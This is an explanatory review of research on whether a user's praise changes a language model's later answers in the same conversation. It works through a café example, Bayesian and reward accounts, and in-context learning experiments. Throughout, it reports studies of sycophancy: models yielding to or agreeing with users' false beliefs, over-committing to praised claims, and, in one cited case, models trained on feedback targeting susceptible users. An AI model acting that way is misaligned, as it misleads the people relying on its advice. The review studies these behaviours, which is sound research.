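# Does praising a language model change its later answers in the same conversation?

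## What the question means and how it could be tested

Praise here means any user message that approves of something the model said, such as thanking it for a good answer or calling its explanation convincing. Users sometimes praise wrong answers, so it matters how praise affects the model's later replies. The model might repeat the praised idea more often, express more confidence in it than the evidence supports, or stop correcting it. Praise might also have no effect on its answers.

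A related question is whether praise works like a reward. In training, developers reward a model by scoring its outputs and adjusting the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Praise in a chat looks similar, but the model receives it as text in the conversation.

### Context and weights

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. What it produces depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set in training, and on its context, which is all the text the model reads before its next reply, including its own earlier replies. During an ordinary chat only the context changes. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) expresses this in a formula:

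$$y \sim p(y \mid P, x; \theta)$$

The model samples its reply $y$ from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt $P$, the current input $x$ and the weights $\theta$. Praise adds a few words to $P$ but does not change $\theta$.

The model keeps no other record of the conversation. According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, each request is independent and stateless, and a developer who wants to continue a conversation sends the earlier messages again with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the same arrangement for the Claude models. Both companies also offer to store the transcript, so that the developer sends only the new message. The model still depends on the transcript, and OpenAI still bills for the earlier input.

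A chat model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. A compliment from ten messages back is therefore still part of the input, unless the conversation has outgrown the context window (the most text a model can handle in one request) and the application has cut or summarised the older part.

Praising a model in a chat does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out, but the praise can still affect later chats if it is saved. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, distinguishes adaptation in context, in storage and in the parameters. Adaptation in context ends with the session. In storage, the system writes notes to an external store and reads them in later sessions. In the parameters, the weights change after release. For example, a chatbot with a memory feature might note that a user found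 an explanation convincing and read that note a week later. A developer might also train a later version on users' reactions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

Recent research has made the distinction between using a model and changing it less clear. Liu (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an open model with 27 billion parameters access to its weights and its graded answers. The model edited its weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. To do this, it needed special tools and graded answers, which an ordinary chat doesn't provide.

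Praise leaves the model's weights unchanged, but that does not settle whether it acts like a reward, because a message in the context can have the same effect as a small change to the weights for as long as it remains there. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed that running a simplified model with some context is mathematically equivalent to running it without that context but with slightly altered weights in one layer. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the result to a modern design, Google's Gemma 3. A version with suitably altered weights and no context generated the same tokens as the original model with the context.

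### One conversation, five replies

Suppose the owner of a café asks a chatbot why sales fell by a fifth in March, and mentions that another café has opened nearby. The model answers that the new café has drawn customers away. Call this explanation X. It is possible but doubtful, because the owner has not said where the customers went, and roadworks or a price rise would explain the drop equally well. The owner replies, and a little later asks whether to cut prices. The answer depends partly on whether X is true, because a price cut might win customers back from a rival but would do little about roadworks.

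The owner's reply to X can take five forms.

| Reply | What the owner writes |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing; the owner goes straight to the question about prices |
| Neutral acknowledgement | "OK, I have read that." |
| Compliment | "Great answer, very clearly put." |
| Endorsement | "I agree, your explanation is convincing. It is the new café." |
| Endorsement with a reason | "I agree, it is the new café. Two of my regulars told me they go there now." |

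Praise includes both compliments, which express approval of quality or effort without calling the claim true, and endorsements, which state that the claim is right or convincing. Real messages often mix the two ("Great answer, I agree"), which makes it hard to tell which part had an effect.

Of the five replies, only the last one states any evidence. Two regulars changing cafés does not explain a fall of a fifth, but it makes X somewhat more likely, so a sensible adviser would take it into account. The bare endorsement is harder to judge, because the owner knows the business and may have grounds for agreeing, but may also just be repeating what the model said. Probability theory can address how much such a message should change a rational reasoner's view.

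### Reward and distortion

Praise acts as an in-context reward if it makes the approved behaviour more likely later in the conversation, without changing the model's weights. This definition concerns only how often the behaviour occurs, so it applies whether or not the model enjoys praise. But someone has to specify the behaviour, and a compliment often leaves it unclear. Suppose a model blames a problem on X alone, in a brief and confident answer, and the user replies "Great answer". The model could become more likely to repeat that X is the cause, to blame a single cause for the next problem, or to write in the same style. An experimenter who counts only repetitions of X would miss the other two effects.

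Praise distorts if it makes later answers less accurate, less calibrated or less open to correction. Calibration is the match between a model's confidence, stated or measured, and how often it is right. If a model gives 90% confidence to ten explanations and six of them are correct, it is overconfident by 30 points. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, uses the standard summary measure, expected calibration error:

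$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

A researcher computes expected calibration error by sorting $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, taking the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averaging the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins. This requires many questions with known answers, so a single conversation cannot show poor calibration.

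Praise can act as a reward without distorting the model's answers. Suppose the model works out the café's average weekly takings and leaves out a week when the café was shut, and the owner approves of the method. If the model then keeps leaving out closed weeks when it might otherwise have forgotten to, the praise has made a behaviour more likely and improved the answers. Praise can also distort answers without acting as a reward. If the model would have repeated X in every conversation anyway, praise cannot make it repeat X more often, but it may still lead the model to say that it is 90% sure when it would otherwise have said 60%.

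The main distortion here is over-commitment, which means keeping a claim, or confidence in it, beyond what the evidence supports. Over-commitment has to be judged by the evidence the model had at the time. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue for this standard more generally, for models that revise their answers in light of new text. Whether the revised answer turns out correct is a poor test of whether the revision was justified, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. By this standard, a model that becomes slightly more confident in X after hearing about the two regulars has not over-committed, even if roadworks were the real cause.

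Over-commitment could come from anchoring, in which a model's earlier answer pulls its later answers towards it, with or without praise. It could also come from sycophancy, shifting answers towards what the user seems to want at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. Definitions of sycophancy vary. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular one to Sharma and colleagues, in which the model favours responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) count five main ways of measuring sycophancy and find it hard to separate from neighbouring concepts. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) studies one form, the model's excessive praise of the user, which is the reverse of the case considered here.

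Praise makes it hard to tell anchoring from sycophancy. In many sycophancy tests, the user disputes the model's answer, and a sycophantic model changes it while an anchored model keeps it. When the user endorses the answer instead, both tendencies make the model more likely to repeat it. Repetition after praise is therefore, on its own, very little evidence of which tendency caused it.

### What a test can measure

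The simplest measure is whether the model repeats the claim. In the café case, a researcher can check whether the advice on prices assumes X. The test needs several replies per conversation because a model's replies vary. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, took 20 samples for every item in a study of how often models abandon an answer under pressure. They point out that if a model abandons its answer in 20% of samples, its most likely reply is still to keep it, so a test that records only that reply will report no effect.

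A model's confidence in an answer can change even when it repeats that answer. To measure confidence, a researcher can ask the model for a percentage or read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used the second method in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. They gave models questions with two options, took the probability of the token "a" or "b" at the point where the answer appears, and rescaled it so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. They then tracked confidence in the model's first choice, even if it later switched to the other option. This method works well for fixed options, but an open explanation such as X has no single answer token, so researchers have to use stated percentages or repeated sampling instead.

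Self-correction and response to counter-evidence both concern openness to correction, but they need different tests. To test self-correction, the user adds no new information, and the researcher checks whether the model's answer to the question about prices includes an unprompted admission that X was only a guess. To test response to counter-evidence, the user supplies a fact that counts against X, such as that takings began to fall two weeks before the new café opened, and the researcher measures how far the model's confidence in X drops. A model may pass one test and fail the other, for example by never raising a doubt unprompted but abandoning X as soon as the user supplies the dates.

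Other text in the context besides the claim may matter too. In a review of earlier experiments, *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) reports Huang's finding that planting a wrong derivation in the model's earlier answer made it harder for the model to accept a valid correction. So a model may be easier to correct in a test that plants only the words "it is the new café" than in one that plants a full paragraph arguing for X.

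Researchers can also measure tone, since a model may write more warmly or thank the user after praise. A warmer tone does not distort the answer if the advice and caveats stay the same. If the caveats disappear, the researcher should count this as a change in expressed confidence.

### Why the test needs a matched control

Models repeat their earlier answers even without praise. In an experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B answered questions about the latitudes of cities, received advice, and could then change its answer. Averaged over the kinds of advice, it changed its answer in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when that answer was visible. When the answer was visible and the advice was neutral, it never changed its answer. Praise could not raise the repetition rate in that last condition, which was already 100%, but a researcher who praised the model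 and saw it repeat itself every time might still credit the praise. With a model like this, praise could show an effect only on confidence or on the response to counter-evidence.

Confidence can also drift without praise. Harshavardhan asked three models to elaborate over five turns, using neutral requests such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?", and compared the results with asking the same question five times in fresh conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became slightly less confident over the five turns, while the other two models showed no significant change. The multi-turn condition had only 15 questions per model, so the sizes of these shifts are uncertain, but this is the right design for separating the effect of a long conversation from random variation between replies.

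A matched control is the same conversation with only the praising message removed or made neutral. Let $h$ be the conversation up to and including X, $r$ the owner's reply and $q$ the later question. The test compares $p(y \mid h, r, q; \theta)$, the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives the answer $y$, for different versions of $r$ while $h$, $q$ and $\theta$ stay the same. It is hard to change only one feature of $r$ at a time.

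Gupta and colleagues show how easily an unintended difference between prompts can distort a comparison. They re-examined SycEval, a benchmark that had found models more likely to give way to an objection when it came before their answer than when it came after. At the benchmark's two weakest levels of pressure, the early objection also named a specific alternative answer, while the late one did not. Naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's assertion by 14 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. When both objections named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. Moving a formatting instruction from one message to another also made one model give way more often and another less often.

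The five replies to the café owner's chatbot have the same problem. The endorsement mentions the new café again, while the compliment and the neutral acknowledgement do not. If the endorsement makes X more frequent, the cause could be the owner's agreement or just the second mention. A fairer control would name X without approving of it ("So your explanation is the new café"). To find out what the reason contributes, a researcher also needs a version in which the owner reports what the two regulars said but expresses no view about X. The replies also need to match in length. Gupta and colleagues did this in one comparison by adding an irrelevant sentence, in which the user mentions having looked at the question again that evening.

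The model's reply to the praise may also affect its later answers. After "Great answer" it may write a cheerful paragraph that restates X, and that paragraph becomes part of the context for the question about prices. Researchers can isolate the effect of the praise by putting it in the same message as the question, so that the model doesn't reply in between. To learn what happens in real use, they would need to let the model reply freely, and the result would then combine the effects of the owner's words and the model's.

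Experimenters can also write the first answer themselves, so that every version of the test contains exactly the same X. Anthropic notes that developers using Claude may insert replies the model never produced. However, a planted answer may not have the same effect as one the model reached on its own, and *Position Matters More Than Channel* lists this as untested.

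## What theory predicts

Praise could affect a model's later answers by serving as evidence that the model was right, a reward for the answer it gave, a cue about the kind of conversation it is in, or a trigger for approval-seeking learned in training. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model, but they lead to different predictions about some of the café owner's five replies.

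### Praise as evidence

On this account, the model treats the owner's agreement as information about whether X is true. How informative it is depends on how much more often the owner endorses right explanations than wrong ones. Write $E$ for the endorsement. Bayes' rule gives $P(X \mid E) = P(E \mid X)P(X)/P(E)$, and the same formula holds for $\neg X$, the possibility that X is false. Dividing one by the other removes $P(E)$:

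$$\frac{P(X \mid E)}{P(\neg X \mid E)} = \frac{P(X)}{P(\neg X)} \times \frac{P(E \mid X)}{P(E \mid \neg X)}$$

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the endorsement is if X is true than if X is false.

Suppose the model gives X a probability of 0.70, or odds of 2.33. If the owner endorses 80% of right explanations and 60% of wrong ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.60, or 1.33. An endorsement then raises the odds to 3.11, a probability of about 0.76. If the owner endorses everything, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 0.70, however warm the message. If the owner endorses 90% of right explanations and only 10% of wrong ones, an endorsement would justify a rise to 0.95.

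The same arithmetic applies if the 80/60 owner reads X and does not endorse it. The ratio is then 0.20/0.40, and the probability of X falls to 0.54. A neutral acknowledgement from someone who usually agrees is therefore mild evidence against X. Part of the difference between praise and such an acknowledgement in an experiment may come from this fall.

The percentages have to describe an owner who has just read the model's argument for X. If the argument would have persuaded the owner whether or not X was true, the endorsement is not evidence for X. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which a user tells a chatbot a hypothesis, the chatbot offers examples that fit it, and the user counts them as independent evidence. The user becomes more confident without learning anything new about the world. A language model makes the same mistake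 if it counts an owner's repetition of its argument as evidence, and the error grows with each repetition. If it treated five endorsements from the 80/60 owner as independent, it would raise its probability for X from 0.70 to 0.91, even if the owner had only one reason for all five.

For the five replies, this account predicts little or no change after silence or a neutral acknowledgement. A compliment on clear writing should raise the model's confidence only to the extent that clearly written answers tend to be right. An endorsement without a reason justifies a small rise in confidence, and one with a reason usually justifies a larger rise. If the remark about the two regulars is twice as likely when X is true as when X is false, it alone raises the probability of X to 0.82. The model should not then add the full effect of the owner's endorsement, since the owner may agree only because of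 what the regulars said.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) used Bayes' rule to measure sycophancy. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, the probability of a piece of evidence with and without that outcome, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. The first three answers determine what the last one should be, and the model's Bayesian error is the difference between that value and its actual answer. The method doesn't require a known correct answer, so it also works for moral judgments. They then repeated the last question with an added opinion, attributed either to a named third party or to the user. The third-party version controls for the opinion's value as evidence, and any further shift when the opinion is attributed to the user counts as sycophancy.

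With direct questioning, all six models shifted further when the opinion was the user's than when it was a third party's. The extra shift in log-odds ranged from 0.07 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.16 for Llama 3.2 1B. Assuming natural logarithms, those shifts would raise a probability of 70% to about 71% and 88%, respectively. GPT-4o mini shifted by 0.32 for the third party and by only 0.08 more for the user, so most of its shift was a response to the opinion itself. The user's opinion increased Bayesian error mostly when the model's estimate was already too high. When the estimate was too low, a sycophantic shift often moved it closer to the Bayesian figure by accident.

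BASIL is an imperfect benchmark for praise. Its Bayesian figure does not treat the opinion as evidence, so the justified rise from 0.70 to 0.76 would register as an error. A café owner also knows more about the café than a random third party, which could justify a larger response to the owner's "I believe" than to a stranger's view. Finally, the users in BASIL predict an outcome, whereas the café owner approves an answer the model has already given.

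There is some evidence that recent models weigh claims by their source. Shapira and colleagues gave two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models multiple-choice questions that included a claim supporting a wrong option. The models followed the claim more often when the prompt gave its source a better record of accuracy, and when it came from a credible outside source rather than the user. However, they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

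Some of a claim's effect is unrelated to the evidence it provides. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) used the sentence "One of the listed options is B" as a baseline. That sentence isn't evidence for or against B, so its likelihood ratio is 1. It still raised the probability of B, and on one set of questions its effect was 50–100% as large as that of a professor's statement that the answer was B. Naming the new café in an endorsement could have the same kind of effect.

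### Praise as reward

On the reward account, approval marks the model's previous behaviour as something to repeat, as a high score does in training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for the ideal result of training with rewards:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z_x(\beta)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$ before training, $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets how strongly training pushes towards reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

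Suppose praise has the same effect within a conversation, with a reward of 1 for blaming the new café and 0 for any other explanation. Praise then multiplies the odds that the model blames the café by $e^\beta$, which has the same form as the Bayesian update. With $\beta = 0.29$, a probability of 0.70 again becomes 0.76. The Bayesian figure is the probability that the café is to blame, while this one is the probability that the model says so, but experiments usually infer both from the model's answers. A rise from 0.70 to 0.76 therefore doesn't help decide between the two accounts.

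The two accounts differ in what determines the size of the change. For a Bayesian reasoner, the size depends on how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones, so praise from someone who praises everything has no effect. A reward depends on the approval itself, so indiscriminate praise would still make X more likely. The accounts also differ on disapproval. If disapproval is a reward of −1, it lowers the probability from 0.70 to 0.64, a change as large in log-odds as the rise from praise. A Bayesian reasoner would learn more from the 80/60 owner's refusal to endorse X than from their praise, because that owner endorses most things.

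The reward account predicts that a compliment and an endorsement both make the model repeat what it did, while silence and a neutral acknowledgement have no effect. On this account, the remark about the regulars matters only if it strengthens the approval. Approval should also affect answers to unrelated questions if it reinforces a general habit rather than the claim itself, but a single "Great answer" could reinforce either.

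This account also requires the model to have already learned to continue behaviour that meets with approval, because a chat doesn't change the model's weights. Experiments on in-context reinforcement learning test whether models can do this by putting numerical scores in the prompt.

### Praise as a cue to the kind of conversation

In pretraining, the first stage of training, language models learn to predict text by many different writers. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) proposed the persona selection model to explain how this shapes a chatbot. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a model learns in pretraining to simulate many people and fictional characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains that learning to predict text might encourage this because a writer's values and style tend to stay the same, so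 a model that infers them can predict the rest of the text more easily. In the version *R²A* (2026) describes, the current conversation also helps shape the persona.

Praise would then be a clue to what kind of conversation this is, even if it says nothing about X. Let $c$ be the context and $k$ a kind of conversation. The model's reply is a weighted mixture over the possible kinds:

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\, p(y \mid k, c)$$

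As an invented example, suppose the model gives 75% weight to the conversation being a critical consultation and 25% to it being a friendly exchange. Advisers raise doubts about X in 60% of consultations and 20% of friendly exchanges, so the model raises a doubt half the time. If "Great answer" is three times as common in friendly exchanges as in consultations, it makes the two equally likely, and the chance of a doubt falls from 50% to 40%. The compliment makes the model less likely to correct itself, even though it is not evidence for X.

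Some evidence suggests that a conversation's tone can change a model's persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B during a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, and the model gradually drifted from its usual Assistant persona. Distress is very different from praise, so this result is stronger evidence for a general effect of tone than for any specific effect of praise.

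The cue account predicts that a compliment could affect later answers as much as an endorsement, because both suggest a friendly exchange. "OK, I have read that" suggests a more businesslike exchange, and silence should change the model's expectations little. The remark about the regulars might even encourage doubts, since it suggests that people in the conversation discuss evidence. Any change in tone could carry over to unrelated questions.

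The effect on accuracy is less clear. People also praise good answers on question-and-answer sites, so a compliment might suggest that the model is playing a competent expert and lead to more careful answers. The account doesn't specify which kind of text has more influence, so it can explain either result, which makes it hard to refute.

### Learned approval-seeking

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Many then use preference training, in which people or other models compare answers and the language model learns to produce the preferred kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. If people prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may learn to agree.

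Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early support for this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They compared pairs of answers in Anthropic's published preference data on 23 features and used a regression to find which features predicted the preferred answer. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred.

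Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia worked out when preference training increases agreement with a user's false belief. In simplified notation, the change is

$$\frac{p_1 p_0\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the shares of the model's original replies that agree with the user and that do not, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ in the two groups. Suppose 20% of replies agree, $m_1$ is 1.5 and $m_0$ is 1. Then $Z$ is 1.1 and agreement rises by 7 percentage points, to 27%. If the model never agreed with the false belief to begin with, $p_1$ is zero and training of this kind has nothing to amplify.

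To see how often rewards favour agreement in practice, they took many prompts in which the user was mistaken and generated 64 answers to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. They then scored the answers with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the rest.

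Human preference data seem to favour agreement only weakly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in three datasets preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. It was often largest where the user was right. For false moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but slightly negative in Community Alignment. Rewarding a model for agreeing with users who are right might still teach it to agree with users in general.

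Other researchers have compared saved versions of open models from different stages of training, and they find that much sycophancy appears before preference training:

- Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three model families on three benchmarks. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score that they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.
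- Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 versions of 30 models. In most of them, yielding to the user was present before post-training, the stages that follow pretraining, and later training moved it in either direction. Post-training had more influence on which questions a model yielded on.

Preference training can make a model more sycophantic even when no one has rewarded agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often OLMo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% after preference training, although the data contained almost no examples of users disputing facts. For about half the data, the preferred answers came from a large model that often gave way to objections, and the rejected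 answers came from a small model that rarely did. When the researchers reversed the labels on this half and trained on it alone, the rate fell to 0.6%.

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Yao and colleagues found that models deferred to claims in a prompt even before post-training. But when a user objected to an answer without giving a reason, those early versions mostly kept it, while every post-trained version abandoned its answer more often.

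These tests mostly concern users who disagree, but Huang and Cai also included users who agree. They inserted a verdict on a moral question into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user support it, oppose it or make a neutral remark. In the base version of OLMo 3 7B, which had not yet had preference training, opposition made the model 54 percentage points more likely to abandon the verdict than the neutral remark did, and 84 points more likely than support did. Support therefore made it roughly 30 points less likely to abandon the verdict than the neutral remark did. This suggests that endorsement can strengthen a model's commitment to an answer without preference training, although the supporting message also restated the verdict and the neutral one did not.

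Another test is whether a model's answers depend on who will read them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told models either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief influenced the answers about equally in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that models seek approval only when the user will see the answer, but a trained habit of agreeing could produce the same result.

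For the café owner, approval-seeking predicts the strongest effect from an endorsement, because it shows the model what the owner believes. The reason given for the endorsement should add little. A compliment gives the model no new belief to match, but could still make it less likely to raise doubts that would spoil the mood. The compliment might also reveal what kind of user the owner is. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites work by Williams and colleagues in which models trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when their traits were visible. After silence or a neutral acknowledgement, the model may still favour X, because the owner was the first to mention the new café.

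### Where the predictions overlap

| | Evidence | Reward | Conversational cue | Approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | Little or no change | Approved behaviour becomes more likely, but which behaviour is unclear | Warmer tone, probably fewer doubts | Warmer tone, fewer doubts |
| Endorsement | Confidence rises as far as the user's judgment justifies | X becomes more likely, however poor the user's judgment | Agreement becomes more likely | X becomes more likely because the user believes it |
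| Repetition of X | Rises slightly after endorsement, usually more with a reason | Rises after any approval that the model links to X, falls after disapproval | Rises while the conversation stays agreeable | Rises mainly after endorsement |
| Accuracy | Improves on average if the user is a good judge | Falls if the user approves wrong answers | Could fall through fewer corrections, or rise if praise suggests expertise | Falls when the user is wrong |
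| Unrelated later questions | Little or no change | Approved style or method may carry over | Tone may carry over | Little change unless the user reveals a view |

All four accounts predict that an endorsement makes the model more likely to repeat X, so finding this effect gives little evidence for one account over the others. Finding no effect would not be decisive either if the model already repeats X every time.

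A better test involves a user who endorses everything and has already called two incompatible explanations convincing. Another endorsement from this user should have almost no effect on a model that treats praise as evidence, but the other three accounts still predict an effect. Compliments followed by an unrelated question test something different, since only the reward and cue accounts clearly predict a change in the answer.

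The cue and approval-seeking accounts are the hardest to tell apart, because both predict that a model will use a warmer tone and express fewer doubts after a compliment. Comparing a model before and after preference training could help, but it may not separate them. The model may learn from ordinary text that people rarely contradict someone who has just praised them, and preference training may then strengthen that habit.

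## Experiments with scores and feedback in the context

Researchers can test the reward account most cleanly with numerical scores, because they can change a score from 0 to 1 without changing anything else in the context. A compliment expresses approval, but it also changes the tone of the conversation and reveals something about the user.

### The attempt-and-score loop

Unlike training with rewards, in-context reinforcement learning keeps the weights fixed and gives the model a growing record of its attempts:

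1. The model reads a task and writes an attempt.
2. A scorer, which can be a program, a person or a language model, gives the attempt a number.
3. Software appends the attempt and its score to the context.
4. The model reads the task again together with this record and writes a new attempt.

Before attempt $t$, the record is

$$C_t = \bigl((\tau_1, r_1), (\tau_2, r_2), \dots, (\tau_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\bigr)$$

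where $\tau_i$ is an attempt and $r_i$ its score. The model samples its next attempt from $p(\tau \mid q, C_t; \theta)$, where $q$ is the task. Only $C_t$ changes between rounds, so any steady improvement has to come from the record. It need not come from the scores, though. The model might do better just because it can see what it has already tried.

### Improvement over many scored attempts

In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) ran this loop with several models and tasks. They labelled each number as a reward in the prompt. In some rounds they asked the model to write something unlike its earlier attempts, and in others they asked it to use those attempts to earn a higher reward.

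One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote each solution step by step, and a second copy of GPT-4.1 scored every step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. After 50 rounds, the model had solved 90% of 100 problems. With 50 independent attempts and no record, it solved 49%, even though the experimenters used the true answers to pick the best attempt. Two methods in which the model criticises its own work in words, Self-Refine and Reflexion, reached 47% and 44%.

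The gains were smaller on other tasks. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, GPT-4.1 mini reached an average best score of 88 out of 100 with the loop, 83 with Self-Refine and 75 with independent attempts. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the open model Qwen3 32B solved 47% with the loop and 43% with Self-Refine. Microsoft's Phi-4 solved 40% with either the loop or Reflexion.

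Song and colleagues tested whether the scores mattered by setting them all to zero, and performance fell. It also fell when they kept only the last three attempts in the context. But the zeros are a poor matched control, because they mark even the good attempts as failures. In another version, they removed the scores and asked only for new kinds of answer, which changed the instructions as well as the scores.

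In their most persuasive test, they gave GPT-4.1 mini the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and asked it to write the abstracts, so it could not have known the answers. The score was ROUGE recall, which measures how much of the real abstract's wording appears in the model's version. Over 200 rounds, recall rose to 0.59, compared with 0.44 for the best of 1,024 independent attempts and 0.46 for Reflexion. Recall doesn't penalise extra words, so the model may have learned partly to write longer abstracts, but that would still be learning from the score. The test had no version with random scores, which would have shown whether the improvement depended on the real ones.

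Song and colleagues also gave earlier attempts random scores of 1 or 10 and measured Qwen3 32B's attention heads, the components that control how much weight the model gives to each earlier token. Of 2,048 heads, 597 gave more or less weight to an attempt depending on its score, compared with about 102 expected by chance. The scores therefore affect the model's internal processing, but this result does not show how much they affect its answers.

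### Changing the scores and keeping the attempts

Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, used better controls. They ran the loop with true scores, flipped scores (which made the best attempts look like the worst), random scores and no scores. The main model, Qwen-3.5-9B, worked on 40 tasks each from the ScienceWorld benchmark and two programming benchmarks, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

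Showing earlier attempts improved performance on all three benchmarks, whatever scores accompanied them. On the programming problems, performance was slightly worse with flipped scores than with true ones, but still much better than when no attempts were shown. Performance with random or missing scores was about as good as with true ones. On HumanEval+, for example, it was 3.7 percentage points higher with true scores than with missing scores (95% confidence interval −5.6 to 13.0). The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from true scores but not a moderate one.

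In that experiment, the attempts could also differ between versions of the loop, because each version built up its own record. Kwon and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same five attempts in every version. They used six models and 30 problems from each programming benchmark, for a total of 360 problem-model pairs. In 213 pairs, scored attempts brought no improvement over a fresh start. In 133, they helped, but random or flipped scores worked at least as well as true ones. True scores beat both in only 14 pairs (3.9%).

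This count is a rough guide because it treats a tie as evidence that scores don't matter. If the model solves a problem every time in all three versions, the results can't show which scores work best. Ties were probably common, because true scores came first in only a tenth of the 147 pairs that improved. Without ties, they would have come first by luck in at least a third, even if scores had no effect.

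### Measuring the pull of an earlier attempt

A more sensitive test asks how likely the model is to write a particular attempt again. Kwon and colleagues put ten attempts in the context, $M$, and picked out one of them, $\tau$. They then computed

$$\Delta = \log p(\tau \mid q, M) - \log p(\tau \mid q, M \setminus \{\tau\})$$

The first term is the log-probability that the model writes $\tau$ when $\tau$ is among the ten attempts in the context. The second is the same quantity when only the other nine are there. Both are averaged per token so that long and short programs are comparable. A $\Delta$ of zero means that seeing the attempt didn't change the chance of writing it again.

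Without scores, $\Delta$ was 0.416 for the worst attempt and 0.162 for the best. Seeing the worst attempt therefore made a typical token in it about $e^{0.416} \approx 1.5$ times as likely. True scores lowered $\Delta$ to 0.360 for the worst attempt and raised it to 0.173 for the best. Flipping only the score of the attempt being measured raised $\Delta$ to 0.474 for the worst and lowered it to 0.145 for the best. All four shifts are in the direction that the reward account predicts.

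The shifts are also small. The largest, relative to the version without scores, is 0.058, about 14% of the 0.416 effect of showing the worst attempt at all. But $\Delta$ for the worst attempt is 0.114 higher with a false high score than with a true low one, which is 27% of the effect of showing it. This comparison better measures the difference between praising a bad answer and criticising it.

Kwon and colleagues also drew 500 samples per condition and counted how often the model wrote a program with the same structure as the chosen attempt.

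| What the context contained | Worst attempt repeated | Best attempt repeated |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten attempts, no scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten attempts, true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with the chosen attempt's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, chosen attempt placed first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| True scores, chosen attempt placed last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

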